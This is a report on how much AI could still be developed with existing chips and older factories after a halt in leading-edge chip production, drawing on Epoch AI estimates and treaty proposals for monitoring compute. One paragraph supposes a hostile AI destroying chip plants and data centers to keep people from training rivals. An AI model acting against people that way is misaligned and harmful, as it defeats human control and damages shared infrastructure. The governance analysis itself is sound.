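# How much AI could still be built with existing chips and older chip factories

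## What a halt in chip production would leave behind

People build and run today's AI systems on specialized chips called AI accelerators. According to *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026), an overview by the research group Epoch AI, the Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) makes nearly all of the newest accelerators, mostly at its plants on Taiwan. If those plants and the few like them stopped, no new chips of that class would arrive, but the chips already delivered would keep working. In this report, a production halt means such a stoppage, and the installed base means the chips still usable on the day it happens. How much AI people could still develop afterwards depends on the size and condition of the installed base, what other hardware could do the same work, and how much of all this hardware could be used for a single project.

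### What an AI accelerator does

An ordinary processor works through varied instructions quickly, a few at a time. An accelerator gives up much of that flexibility to perform a huge number of simple multiplications and additions at once. This suits AI because a finished model is essentially a very long list of numbers, called weights, and using the model means multiplying inputs by those weights and adding the results. Most of these calculations do not depend on one another, so they can run at the same time. Nvidia's data-center GPUs (graphics processing units, named after the graphics chips they descend from), Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips all work this way.

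Engineers rate chips by how many arithmetic operations on decimal numbers (FLOPs) they can perform per second. Halving the number of bits used to store each number roughly doubles this speed but makes the calculations somewhat less exact. AI developers have already moved from 32 bits to 8 or even 4. Using fewer bits was one of the few ways to get more work out of existing chips, but Epoch AI sees little room to go further.

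Accelerators are used for training and inference. Training produces a model's weights. Thousands of chips, or many more, run examples through the model, measure how far its predictions miss, adjust every weight to reduce the error, and repeat this for weeks. Inference is the use of the finished model to get answers, and a small group of chips can do it. Grunewald and Phenicie's *How AI Chips Are Made* cites an Epoch AI estimate that about 40 percent of the growth in training computation came from using more chips, 27 percent from better chips and 33 percent from longer runs. A halt in chip production would end the gains from better chips. Developers could still train for longer, but they could put more chips on one run only by taking them from other uses.

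Developing AI takes computing power for experiments and for generating training material with existing models, as well as for the training run itself. *Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025), a supplement to the *AI 2027* scenario, projected that a leading company in 2027 would devote about 35 percent of its computing to experiments and 20 percent to generating data. Those figures are one forecaster's guesses, but a laboratory with only enough chips for one large training run would struggle to improve on the result.

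### Why memory and links matter

AI accelerators can compute only as fast as their memory supplies data, so they carry high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips mounted right beside the processor. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) shows why HBM matters so much with the example of a rack of 72 linked Nvidia Blackwell chips running Kimi K2.6, a large open model whose trillion weights fill 500 gigabytes at 4 bits each. In the example, a user sends 8,000 tokens (word fragments) and gets 1,000 back.

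The rack first processes all 8,000 tokens of the user's text together, so it reads the weights from memory only once and its speed is limited by arithmetic. It then writes the answer one token at a time and must fetch the weights again for each token. Its memory can deliver 576 terabytes a second, so each fetch takes about 0.9 milliseconds, and with only one user the arithmetic units would be idle for almost all of that time. Answering many users at once lets a single fetch serve all of them. In Epoch AI's model, the arithmetic takes as long as the fetch only at around 870 simultaneous users. These figures assume that the chips reach their rated speeds. When Epoch AI fitted the model to 111 measured runs, the chips achieved about 65 percent of their rated arithmetic speed and about 30 percent of their rated memory speed, a loss that includes time spent passing data between chips.

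Traffic between chips is the other constraint. A model too big for one chip's memory has to be split across several, which must then constantly exchange intermediate results. In training, the chips also have to combine their corrections to the weights before the next step can start. The H100, Nvidia's main AI chip of 2023 and 2024, can fetch 3.35 terabytes a second from its own memory but exchange only 0.9 with neighboring chips, according to *How to Evaluate AI Inference Platform Performance in 2026* by GMI Cloud, which rents out such chips. Links between buildings are slower still. Buyers pay heavily for good links, and cables, switches and similar equipment bring in 15 to 20 percent of Nvidia's data-center revenue, according to figures compiled by Epoch AI.

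### Generations of chip factory

Chipmakers label each manufacturing process, or node, with a length in nanometers. The number used to correspond to a physical feature of the transistor, but it is now closer to a trade name for a generation. Each new generation fits more transistors into the same area and uses less electricity per operation.

As of late 2026, the leading edge means the 5-nanometer class and anything finer. It includes Nvidia's H100, which TSMC makes on a refinement of its 5-nanometer process that it markets as 4-nanometer. Intermediate nodes run from roughly 7 to 16 nanometers. The standard example is Nvidia's A100, a 7-nanometer chip that Toews (2023), in *The Geopolitics of AI Chips will Define the Future of AI*, still described as the most important AI chip in the world. Mature nodes are 28 nanometers and older. They are used to make the chips in cars and appliances, but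 Google's first TPU, an inference-only chip that the company began using in 2015, was also made at 28 nanometers.

Besides a processor, a modern accelerator needs high-bandwidth memory (HBM). TSMC joins the two on its own packaging lines, and SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make nearly all of the memory. Dean estimated that AI chips took up at most 3 percent of TSMC's 5- and 3-nanometer output in 2023, and he expected packaging and memory to limit production well before the processor lines did. Epoch AI judged that HBM was perhaps the tightest constraint in late 2025. Losing those three memory makers would therefore nearly halt production even if every processor line survived. Factories elsewhere would also need a source of memory for their processors, whatever node they used.

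### Counting in H100-equivalents

Adding up chips of such different strength requires a common unit. The usual one is the H100-equivalent, or H100e, and its definition is short:

H100e of a chip = its peak 8-bit operations per second ÷ 1.979 × 10¹⁵

The divisor is the H100's rating, which *Largest AI Data Center*, another Epoch AI analysis, calculates by halving Nvidia's advertised figure. The advertised figure assumes that the chip can skip half of its multiplications because one of the factors is zero. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, a database of estimated shipments, applies the same rule to every chip it covers. Google's TPUv7 can do about 2.3 times as many operations per second as an H100, so each one counts as about 2.3 H100e. Amazon's Trainium2 counts as about 0.66 H100e, based on figures in *AI Chip Sales Documentation* (You, Somala and Edelman, 2025). Published specifications for Huawei's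 Ascend 910B vary, and the same documentation gives a range of 560 to 800 trillion operations per second, or 0.28 to 0.40 H100e.

Some authors measure computing power slightly differently. Dean, for example, multiplies operations per second by their bit length, and leaves out chips below a threshold set just under the A100. For most chips the two methods give nearly the same answer, because halving the bit length usually doubles the speed. The choice of which chips to count can change the total more than the choice of unit does.

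The larger problem is that H100e measures only arithmetic speed. Nvidia's H200 has the same 8-bit rating as the H100, so each counts as one H100e. But SemiAnalysis' *AI Chips for LLM Inference* lists the H200 with 141 gigabytes of memory, against the H100's 80, and a memory bandwidth of 4.8 terabytes a second, against 3.35. Nvidia claims that this makes the H200 up to 1.9 times as fast at running one well-known language model. That figure is a vendor's best case, but the H200 is clearly faster.

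An old chip's H100e rating can understate or overstate its usefulness for inference. Nvidia rates the A100 at 624 trillion 8-bit operations a second, or 0.32 H100e, but it has the same 80 gigabytes of memory as the H100 and 60 percent of the memory speed. A data center full of A100s would therefore handle inference better than its H100e total suggests. The rating overstates Google's first TPU because the chip's memory is so slow. Google's engineers reported in 2017 that it could do 92 trillion operations a second, just under 0.05 H100e, with a memory speed of 34 gigabytes a second, a hundredth of the H100's.

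The unit also leaves out networking. Ten thousand H100s count as 10,000 H100e whether they sit in one hall or in ten thousand separate offices, though only those in the hall could readily train a large model. Software is missing too. GMI Cloud reports that two identical H100 clusters can differ twofold in output depending on the program that runs the model, and Google Cloud warns customers in *AI accelerator performance and benchmarking* not to expect a model trained on one make of chip to run well on another without adjustment. After a halt, people would have time to improve software for chips that no longer change, which could reduce some of these differences.

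These omissions have become more important as AI has taken on longer tasks, which rely more on memory. In November 2026 Epoch AI introduced an index that accounts for memory and the links between chips. By that measure, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, the world's capacity for agentic inference (models working through many steps on their own) grew 4.6-fold in a year, while plain 8-bit computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. H100e is still the best single unit for estimating what a stock of chips could train, but it is only a rough guide to how many copies of a finished model the chips could run.

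### Three ways production could stop

In 2023, Toews, a venture investor, considered what would happen if China took Taiwan by force. He thought it almost certain that TSMC's plants there would stop working before China could use them, either because someone destroyed them or because foreign suppliers cut off the materials and servicing they depend on. He expected Samsung to need years to replace the output. In the meantime, the price of access to existing chips would soar, and the big cloud companies that own most of them, along with their allied AI laboratories, would have an advantage over everyone else. His scenario is less severe than a complete halt, because a war that spared the plants TSMC has been building in Arizona and the advanced lines at Samsung and Intel would leave a small supply of new chips.

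*An international agreement to stop.* In March 2023 the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky called in *Time* magazine for governments to shut down the large GPU clusters, cap the computing power anyone may use to train a model, and track every GPU sold, with multinational agreements to stop the work from moving abroad. A treaty like this could also bar leading-edge factories from making AI chips. The factories would stay intact, so production could resume if the treaty failed. The chips that inspectors did not find would matter most, because they would limit what a government or company could build in secret.

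*A hostile AI.* Yudkowsky's 2022 essay *AGI Ruin* uses "burn all GPUs" as a stand-in for an act drastic enough to keep anyone else from building a dangerous AI. He had in mind an AI that acted for its makers, but an AI that had turned on people would also have reason to keep them from training a rival, and a handful of chip plants is a far smaller target than millions of chips. Destroying the plants might not be enough, however. The essay also argues that people cannot simply decide not to build such systems, in part because GPUs are everywhere. For the same reason, an AI that attacked only the plants would still have to worry about every surviving data center that its opponents could switch on.

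The three cases differ in who controls the remaining chips and how long the halt lasts. Under a treaty, the owners of large data centers would be the easiest parties to supervise. In a war, they would benefit most. Against a hostile AI, their data centers would be the obvious next targets, and chips in homes and small offices would matter more because they are hard to find.

### The hardware that would remain

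Most of the remaining computing power would be in accelerators already installed in data centers. Epoch AI estimates that the five largest designers had shipped roughly 20 million accelerators by late 2025. That is a count of individual chips of varying performance, not H100 equivalents. It includes chips that buyers have received but not installed, so some would still be in crates or warehouses.

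Epoch AI's totals exclude gaming graphics cards, although some people use them for AI. These cards do the same kind of arithmetic as data-center GPUs, but they have less memory and are spread across homes around the world, linked only by home internet connections.

The last source is new production from factories that the halt did not affect. Toews pointed out that plants in the United States, Europe and Israel can make older kinds of processor in volume, and he expected companies to use these chips for some AI work. The same training run would cost more, take longer and use more electricity on them.

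## Three views of how much the remaining hardware matters

People who have thought about cutting off the supply of AI chips disagree about what the chips already in use could still do. Some believe those chips are enough to build a dangerous AI, so closing the factories would leave much of the danger in place. Others think AI has improved mainly because the supply of computing power keeps growing, so progress would slow sharply soon after the supply stopped. A third group expects the outcome to depend on who controls or can shut down the very large data centers that train the most capable models.

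Most of these writers were considering a treaty or a war rather than this exact question, and several hold more than one of these views.

### Existing chips may already be enough

The fullest argument for worrying about existing chips comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that Yudkowsky co-founded. In November 2025 its technical governance team published a draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). Under the treaty, the United States and China would lead other countries in stopping anyone from building superintelligence, defined as an AI able to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. The treaty would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, about a third of what the Chinese company DeepSeek used for its V3 model. Runs above 10²² FLOP would need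 approval.

The draft would require governments to find the chips that people already own as well as track new ones. Scher and colleagues expected readers to object that this was wasted effort, since new chips would soon make up most of the world's computing power. They reply that the danger comes from the absolute number of unmonitored chips, whatever their share of the total. If a million unmonitored chips could train a superintelligence, they could still do so after the monitored stock had grown to fifty million. The objection would not apply in a production halt, because existing chips would make up nearly all of the total.

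The team therefore treats a halt in production as a fallback. Its draft lets factories keep making AI chips as long as inspectors can follow each one to a monitored site, and stops production only where they cannot. If monitoring failed, the next step would be a complete ban on new AI chips, and governments would still have to deal with the chips already sold. The team also admits that leaving those chips in place is risky, because a country that abandoned the treaty might be able to build a superintelligence quickly. If the world had scrapped both its chips and its factories, that country might need a decade or more just to rebuild the equipment.

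The draft sets a low limit on unmonitored AI chips. Governments would have to monitor any group with more computing power or more memory than 16 H100s, which have 1,280 gigabytes in total. Chips count as one group if they sit in the same place, work on a task together, or have links between their servers that carry more than 25 gigabits a second, which is faster than internet connections outside data centers. The memory test should keep people from training a model across many small groups that each stay under the limit. It also covers older chips whose usefulness is understated when measured in H100e. Seventeen A100s come to only about 5.4 H100e, but at 80 gigabytes each they would exceed the memory limit.

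Scher and colleagues give several reasons for choosing a limit of 16 chips. A cap on unmonitored chips limits how fast anyone can train in secret. At half of their rated 8-bit speed, 16 H100s would take about a week to reach 10²² FLOP and two years to reach 10²⁴. Someone with that much undeclared hardware could do a run that needed approval, but a prohibited run would be impractical. The team also thinks training on this scale probably poses little risk, provided that research into better methods stops too. The limit would affect few private individuals, because 16 H100s cost about $500,000 in mid-2025. A lower limit would be harder to enforce, since small groups of chips are hard to find. The team expects even a limit of 16 to be hard to enforce, but says it might have to fall to 8.

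Each country would have 120 days to list every group of chips above the limit and bring it into a declared site. Large data centers could stay where they are, under their present owners, with inspectors present. Owners of smaller clusters might have to move their chips into a larger data center and use them remotely, as cloud customers already do. The team wants the chips in known places because current chips lack the security features that would let inspectors check on them remotely, and because governments could more easily disable them if a country broke the treaty. It sees destroying the chips as the only feasible alternative. Broken chips would count as working until inspectors had certified their destruction, and owners could not salvage parts from them without permission.

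The team's argument about software bears most directly on a production halt. Researchers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computation, and Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the amount needed falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a model that would take 16 H100s two years to train with today's methods would take them less than three months with the methods available two years from now. Progress can also come in jumps. The researchers behind that estimate credit the transformer, the design language models now rely on, with a sevenfold reduction on its own. If the trend went on long enough, home computers would become dangerous. For this reason the team also wants to ban much of the research, and does not claim that limits on chips would work alone.

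Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, suggest a stricter limit. In *But you're advocating control of how many advanced AI computer chips individuals can own*, part of the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they propose making it illegal for an individual to own more than about eight unmonitored H100s. They do not claim that nine H100s could produce a superintelligence. They argue that nobody needs to find out exactly where the danger begins, because everyone dies if the limit is too high, whereas a limit that is too low only slows the interesting projects of a few people who would otherwise have spent at least $270,000 on chips. They add that a ban on new language models and new computing power would still leave a gap, because people could study existing models to learn how to build more efficient ones.

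In *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, the research organization Forethought criticizes a proposed agreement between the United States and China and describes another way existing chips could suddenly become more dangerous. If such an agreement forbids developers to use certain software improvements, the improvements accumulate unused. Anyone who broke the agreement could then apply them all at once, and Forethought thinks a single secret project might reach superintelligence within a week. It also expects more and more companies and countries to acquire the necessary computing power and software during the 2030s. A production halt would slow the spread of computing power but not of software.

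None of this shows that existing chips could produce a superintelligence. The MIRI team writes that nobody knows how much training would be dangerous, and it expects models trained with less than 10²⁴ FLOP to be safe with current methods. Its case rests on caution and on the threefold yearly trend. Researchers achieved that trend while their computing power for experiments grew each year, and they might not be able to keep it up on a fixed supply.

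### Progress may need a growing supply

Scher and colleagues at MIRI also give an argument for the opposite view. They write that recent advances in AI have followed "first and foremost" from putting more computing power into training. If so, a halt in chip production would remove the main cause of progress.

Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI had the equivalent of about 100,000 H100s at the end of 2023, 400,000 a year later and 1.7 million at the end of 2025, roughly a fourfold increase each year. The largest training runs have grown at a similar pace. The world's total stock of AI computing power grew about threefold in 2025, so OpenAI's share has been growing. Epoch AI calls the scaling of computing power "the key physical trend driving frontier AI progress," but doubts that the trend can last even with every factory running, because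 companies already spend close to $1 trillion a year on AI chips and data centers.

Epoch AI's estimates suggest how soon a production halt would slow the leading AI companies, though Epoch did not consider a halt itself. At the end of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic together probably used 15 to 20 percent of the AI computing power in operation. Even if they took over every other AI chip in the world after a halt, their computing power would grow only five- to sevenfold, equal to 14 to 16 months of growth at a rate of fourfold a year. In practice they would get much less, because Google and Meta own about a third of the world's AI computing power and have their own uses for it.

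Epoch AI sees no reason to expect progress to hit a "wall" if the leading companies run out of room to grow around 2029. Companies that spent the same amount each year would still be adding chips, the chips would still be getting better, and developers could research and train new models with the computing power they had. But this assumes that new chips keep arriving. After a halt, developers could still do research and train models on a fixed stock of chips, and the main disagreement with people who fear existing chips is over how much progress developers could make that way.

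*Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines*, an essay on an online forum, also argues that a war over Taiwan would almost certainly slow AI progress by disrupting access to computing power. Most AI forecasts leave such a war out or assume that it would start because of AI. According to the essay, China might well act for other reasons, before either government takes advanced AI seriously.

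How long the slowdown lasted would depend on how quickly other companies could replace TSMC. The essay cites one estimate that rivals would need 20 months to catch up, and another that world production of microprocessors would fall to the level of the early 2000s for perhaps 15 years. Because these estimates differ so widely, the essay supports the claim that progress would slow but gives little indication of how long. The author calls these thoughts mostly speculation and asks for proper modeling by people who know more.

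The United States would still have some production at home, while China, which also depends on Taiwan for much of its computing power, would lose access to American chips. The author thinks the United States might therefore keep a good part of its lead. If each country disabled the other's factories, the larger American stock of existing chips might itself become an advantage.

Governments already act on the belief that chip supply matters. The United States restricts sales of advanced chips to China, and a writer in Lawfare suggests that Beijing could look for ways to slow American progress in turn if it believed a breakthrough was near. Slowing a rival is a more modest aim than stopping AI, however, and none of these writers predicts that progress would stop entirely. The argument that it would nearly stop is an inference from how closely past progress has followed the growth of computing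 power, and the leading developers have not yet had to work for years with a fixed supply.

### A few large sites may decide the outcome

Specialists in compute governance, the idea that governments can regulate AI by controlling the chips it runs on, are more concerned with who has access to the chips than with how many there are. In *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), the United Nations' scientific advisers call computing power one of the most promising places to check what AI developers are doing. Their first technical argument is that nobody can build advanced AI without it. Governments could control where chips go, or chipmakers could build controls into them.

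In *Keep the Future Human*, Anthony Aguirre compares large amounts of computing power to enriched uranium, because both are scarce, expensive and hard to produce. He thinks AI chips would be far easier to manage than uranium. Manufacturers can give them security features like the ones that make a stolen phone useless.

The largest data centers are also hard to hide. In *What Would It Take to Shut Down Global AI Development?*, another page of their supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares point out that these sites hold hundreds of thousands of chips, each using about as much electricity as an American home. They think governments could find and monitor every relevant site as long as training a leading model takes more than 100,000 chips. They also think stopping AI chip production would be simple because so few companies can make the chips. They support very low limits because they worry about what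 happens once algorithms improve and training needs fewer chips.

Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, divide the work of enforcing an AI agreement into three tasks: preventing the misuse of monitored chips, keeping new chips from reaching unmonitored places, and finding chips that are already hidden. They believe governments could manage monitored sites, because in the worst case an operator can cut power to a whole facility from a single point. They think governments could also control new chips, if necessary by closing the few factories that make them.

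A production halt would complete that second task at once, but the search for hidden chips would remain. Koopmanschap and Barten write that enough hidden chips could be used to violate an agreement without any other chips. They expect the search to become impossible before the other controls fail, because a dangerous model will need less and less computing power and smaller sites look much like ordinary buildings.

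In July 2026 the AI Futures Project, the group behind the *AI 2027* scenario, published the optimistic *AI 2040: Plan A*. It proposes that the United States and China jointly monitor the world's AI chips. Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the text, reports in his Astral Codex Ten post *Introducing Plan A* (2026) that the project estimates the two governments could locate 98.5 percent of existing chips, since most are in giant data centers and sales records would lead to the rest. They would then move the chips to sites that both countries could inspect. The project calculates that a country secretly training an AI on the missing 1.5 percent would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage.

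That 1.5 percent is less reassuring as an absolute number. Epoch AI estimates that chip companies had sold about 20 million H100e worldwide by the end of 2025, and 1.5 percent of that is 300,000 H100e, three quarters of what OpenAI had at the end of 2024. A single country probably wouldn't hold all of it. Alexander also reports the figure of more than a decade without showing the calculation. Still, a small share of a large total is the sort of case the MIRI team had in mind when it argued that absolute numbers matter more than shares.

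In Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, Alexander reports Plan A's estimate that training one leading model on ordinary devices would take 5 to 10 percent of all the phones and computers in the world, linked together. He can barely imagine the Chinese government organizing this, and he is sure that it could not do so in secret.

Large sites may matter less if large training runs are banned. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, point out that companies free to train as they like will probably use a few large data centers. Under a treaty forbidding large runs, violators would try to hide, perhaps by spreading the work over many sites with around 5,000 chips each. Better methods for training across long distances would help them. Scher and Thiergart therefore recommend tracking the chips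 themselves instead of relying on finding secret data centers. Alexander also accepts a time limit. He writes that once someone can train a dangerous AI on the kind of hardware a university owns, no country could be sure that others were keeping to an agreement.

### Where the three views part

Much of this disagreement is about facts, and these questions would do most to settle it:

1. **How many AI chips exist?** A larger stock would strengthen the case of those who fear existing chips. It would also make any fraction that governments failed to find more dangerous.
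2. **Where are the chips, and how many could governments find?** Alexander writes that most are in giant data centers. But Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI's public survey of large sites has identified facilities holding only about 15 percent of them.
3. **How long would the chips last?** Scher and colleagues put the life cycle of an AI chip at only a few years, and their treaty would allow factories to replace aging ones. If chips failed that quickly in a production halt, the danger from existing hardware would fade without anyone confiscating it, and so would the value of controlling large sites.
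4. **What could a fixed stock of chips train?** People who fear existing chips expect better algorithms to make up for missing hardware. People who expect progress to stall doubt that algorithms would keep improving at the same rate without more computing power for experiments.
5. **How much could gaming graphics cards add?** Koopmanschap and Barten leave consumer graphics cards out of their analysis. The MIRI team's definition of an AI chip allows for any hardware that people can effectively repurpose for AI.
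6. **Can people pool scattered hardware?** If they can, controlling the largest sites would settle much less than Plan A assumes, and a limit of 16 H100e per site would be easier to get around.
7. **What could older factories still make?** Koopmanschap and Barten think that nobody could build a secret factory for leading AI chips today, but that this would become feasible if dangerous models needed much less computing power. Scher and colleagues would restrict sales to countries outside the treaty of any chip made at 28 nanometers or finer, which takes in a much older generation than the one that makes today's accelerators.

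## How many AI chips exist

No public register of AI chips exists, and the companies that design them seldom disclose how many they have shipped. The most detailed public estimates come from Epoch AI's sales database, which puts worldwide sales at about 20 million H100e by the end of 2025. Epoch's later growth figures imply about 31 million by the middle of 2026 and, if growth has continued at a similar pace, 45 to 50 million by the end of the year. Somewhat fewer would be running on the day of a halt, because installation takes time.

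### How Epoch AI makes its estimate

Epoch AI starts its Nvidia estimate with the revenue the company reports for AI computing hardware, which excludes most networking equipment and was $102.3 billion in the fiscal year that ended in January 2025. Epoch splits each quarter's revenue among chip models, relying mostly on what Nvidia's executives tell investors. It then divides each model's revenue by its average price to get a number of chips, and multiplies that number by the model's H100e rating. The prices come from press reports and analysts, so Epoch enters them as ranges, such as $25,000 to $32,000 for an H100 or H200 sold in 2024.

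Nvidia has made one disclosure that can be used to check Epoch's model. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, announced that by October 2025 the company had shipped 4 million chips of the Hopper generation (the H100 and H200) and 6 million of the next generation, Blackwell, both excluding China. Huang counted the two pieces of silicon in each Blackwell chip separately, so the 6 million are 3 million chips by the usual count. Epoch's model gave 4.3 million Hoppers and 2.54 million Blackwells. Its Blackwell figure was about 15 percent too low, perhaps because the model assumed slightly too high a price or assigned too much revenue to Hopper.

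The estimates for other companies are weaker. Google buys its TPUs through the chip company Broadcom, which reports its revenue from AI chips but not how much of it comes from Google. Epoch estimates Google's share, then works out a price from the cost of making each TPU and Broadcom's likely profit margin. It estimates that Google pays about $12,000 for a TPUv7. A semiconductor research firm put the price at $8,000, which would mean 50% more chips for the same money. For Huawei, Epoch combines outside analysts' estimates, which range from 200,000 to 450,000 for Ascend 910B chips made in 2024.

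The clearest correction to Epoch's chip estimates came from Amazon. In January 2026, Epoch estimated that Amazon had 2.5 million Trainium2 chips, based largely on what it knew about two big data centers. Amazon then disclosed a figure of 1.4 million. Epoch's estimate was 1.8 times that number, but the difference was only about 0.7 million H100 equivalents in a world total of roughly 20 million.

Most of Epoch AI's 90 percent ranges run from about two thirds of the central estimate to one and a half times it. For a total of 20 million H100e, that would mean 13 to 30 million. The uncertainty about the total is probably smaller, because the ranges are for particular chips and periods, and unrelated errors partly cancel when added together. The evidence is also best for Nvidia, whose chips account for most of the computing power.

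Epoch's total is too low because it omits some years and some chipmakers. Its records begin in 2022 for Nvidia, 2023 for Google and 2024 for the other designers. The database has added Cambricon, a Chinese designer, to its original five companies, but some smaller makers are still missing. Epoch also counts no sales of Nvidia's L40, a weaker data-center chip for which one analyst had forecast $2 to 3 billion in sales for 2023. This doesn't lower the estimate, because Epoch's method treats that revenue as H100 sales. Epoch also doesn't subtract chips that have broken or been retired, which makes the total too high, but only slightly so far because so much of the stock is new.

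### Chips and H100-equivalents

About 20 million AI chips had been sold by the end of 2025, with a combined computing power of about 20 million H100e. The two numbers are similar only because the many weaker chips happened to offset the stronger Blackwells.

Epoch AI's quarterly data show that, for some chip models, the number of chips is far higher than their computing capacity in H100 equivalents (H100e). In the first nine months of 2024, Google received about 1.15 million TPUv5e chips, which are built mainly for inference, but these equaled only about 230,000 H100e. Nvidia sold 2 million H100s and H200s in the same period, equal to 2 million H100e. It also sold about 640,000 H20s, which it had weakened to comply with American export rules for China, and these added less than 100,000 H100e. By late 2025, Nvidia had made about half of all AI chips, and its chips provided over 66 percent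 of the total computing capacity, according to Epoch.

News reports sometimes mix counts of chips with counts of H100-equivalents. In August 2026, Satariano, Mozur and colleagues wrote in the New York Times that data centers held about 20 million AI chips and would hold about 200 million by the end of 2028. Later in the article they describe the 200 million as H100-equivalents, the unit Epoch uses to forecast the total. Because chips are becoming more powerful, the number of actual chips in 2028 would be much smaller. The forecast also assumes that factories keep producing chips, so if production halted, the growth it projects after that point would not happen.

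### Chips sold and chips running

Epoch AI's totals include chips that buyers have not yet installed, so it estimated how many were running at the end of 2025 by assuming a delay between sale and use. With a three-month delay, the chips running were those sold by the end of September, about 16 million H100e. With a six-month delay, the estimate is about 12 million.

Evidence is mixed on how long it takes to install chips after their sale is recorded. CoreWeave, a company that rents out AI chips, reported in May 2025 that installation took about three months, and by late 2025 it had cut this to weeks. But Nvidia may record a sale when it delivers chips to a company that builds servers, well before a data center receives them. Some chips also sit unused until buildings or electricity are available. Epoch calculated in *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* (January 2026) that the chips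 it tracked would draw over 10 gigawatts, about twice New York City's average consumption. A whole data center typically uses around twice as much power as the chips inside it.

After a halt, operators could keep installing chips they had already received. If production had stopped at the end of 2025, running capacity could still have risen from 12 or 16 million H100e to 20 million over the following months, an increase of a quarter to two thirds. Developers would probably not feel the full effect of the halt until operators had installed these chips.

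### How fast the stock has been growing

Epoch AI has published several growth rates, which differ because they cover different periods and measure different things. Emberson (2026), in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*, estimated that computing capacity had grown by a factor of 3.3 a year since 2022. A summary of the analysis, *Global AI compute capacity doubles every seven months* (2026), gives a 90 percent range of 2.7 to 4.1. Emberson fitted the trend to the computing power sold each quarter, so it measures growth in new supply. Quarterly sales grew about sixfold in 2023, when the success of ChatGPT set off a rush to buy H100s.

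Growth then slowed. *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (Juniewicz and You, October 2026) found that quarterly sales had grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024. A sixfold rise followed by two years of 2.5-fold growth is a 37.5-fold increase in three years, or about 3.3 times a year, so the older figure is a fair average for the whole period but overstates recent growth. Epoch AI sees some signs of a further slowdown, but they are not statistically significant and may reflect a pause before Nvidia's next generation of chips, Rubin. Nvidia had not recorded any Rubin sales by the end of July 2026.

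The total stock of AI chips responds to changes in sales with a delay, because each quarter's chips add to all the earlier ones. It tripled in 2025 and grew 2.6 times in the year to mid-2026, close to the growth rate of sales. The 2.6 figure comes from Epoch's November 2026 analysis, Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, which compared the stock's peak 8-bit speed with its capacity for agentic inference.

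| Date | Total sold, million H100e | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-2023 | 0.6 | Sum of Epoch AI's quarterly estimates for Nvidia and Google |
| Mid-2024 | 3.6 | Sum of Epoch AI's quarterly estimates |
| Mid-2025 | 12 | Epoch AI |
| End of 2025 | 20 | Epoch AI |
| Mid-2026 | 31 | 12 million × 2.6 |
| End of 2026 | 45 to 50 | Projection at 2.15 to 2.6 times a year |

The lower rate in the last row is implied by Epoch AI's forecast of 200 million H100e at the end of 2028, ten times the total three years earlier. Sales in the second half of 2026 seem strong enough to support that forecast. According to Epoch's *Data Insights*, Broadcom shipped about 800,000 TPUs in the third quarter, equivalent to 2 million H100e, or half of what the entire industry sold in the last quarter of 2025.

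Capacity for agentic inference grew 4.6-fold in the year to mid-2026, mainly because Blackwell chips have much better memory and faster links. Epoch's index estimates how many requests a chip can serve at once during a long task, with 262,000 tokens already stored and about 1,000 new ones to process. According to a Russian report on the analysis, *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза*, a GB300, the rack-linked version of Nvidia's newest Blackwell chip, has eight times the inference capacity of an H200 on this index. The GB300's lead in peak speed is far smaller.

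These inference figures are calculated, and real performance can be lower. When Epoch checked its predictions against Kimi K3, a large language model, a GB300 reached only about half the predicted output. If other chips fall short by a similar proportion, the estimated growth rate would still be about right, but if Blackwell chips fall short by more than the others, the index overstates growth. Epoch also expects growth to slow. Chips sold in the second quarter of 2026 added 3.3 times as much inference capacity as those sold a year earlier, less than the 4.6-fold growth of the whole stock, and Epoch predicts that a Rubin chip will have only about 2.2 times the capacity of a GB300.

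### What the stock consists of and how old it is

By mid-2026 Blackwell chips provided about half of the world's peak AI computing power and 73 percent of its capacity for agentic inference. The two versions of the newer B300 alone supplied 47 percent of the inference capacity, and Google's TPUv7 supplied another 14 percent. Hopper chips, which dominated sales in 2023 and 2024, had fallen to about a seventh of peak computing power, based on Epoch AI's estimate that Nvidia had sold 4.3 million of them outside China by October 2025. Epoch AI estimates that around 2 million of these, or nearly half, are probably H200s, which have more memory. Older Google chips, Amazon's and Huawei's processors, AMD's accelerators and Nvidia's A100s make up much of the rest.

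Rapid growth also makes the stock young. If the total grows by a factor g each year, last year's total was 1/g of today's, and everything else is less than a year old. In general:

Share of the stock less than n years old = 1 − 1/gⁿ

With g at 2.6, about 62 percent of the stock is under one year old and about 85 percent is under two. The real stock is slightly younger, because the formula assumes constant growth and growth was faster before mid-2025. Of the 31 million H100e sold by mid-2026, about 19 million were less than a year old and another 8 million were between one and two years old, which together make up about 88 percent. Only about 2 percent were more than three years old, so subtracting them all would hardly change the total.

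These are shares of computing power, with age measured from the date of sale. The stock would be older if measured in individual chips, because it takes several old chips to match a new one. It would be younger if measured in inference capacity, because at a growth rate of 4.6 times per year, about 78 percent of that capacity was less than a year old.

Most of the chips in the stock would therefore be new when a halt began, and they would reach old age at about the same time. Growing sales have so far hidden the effect of retirements. Without new chips, the stock would shrink at a rate that depends on how long each chip lasts.

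### A halt one year earlier or later

Because most of the stock is recent, the date of a halt in production would greatly affect how much computing capacity remained. Had production stopped in mid-2025, most B300s would not have been made, and the world would have had about 12 million H100e, 39 percent of what it had a year later. Its inference capacity would have been only about 22 percent of the mid-2026 level.

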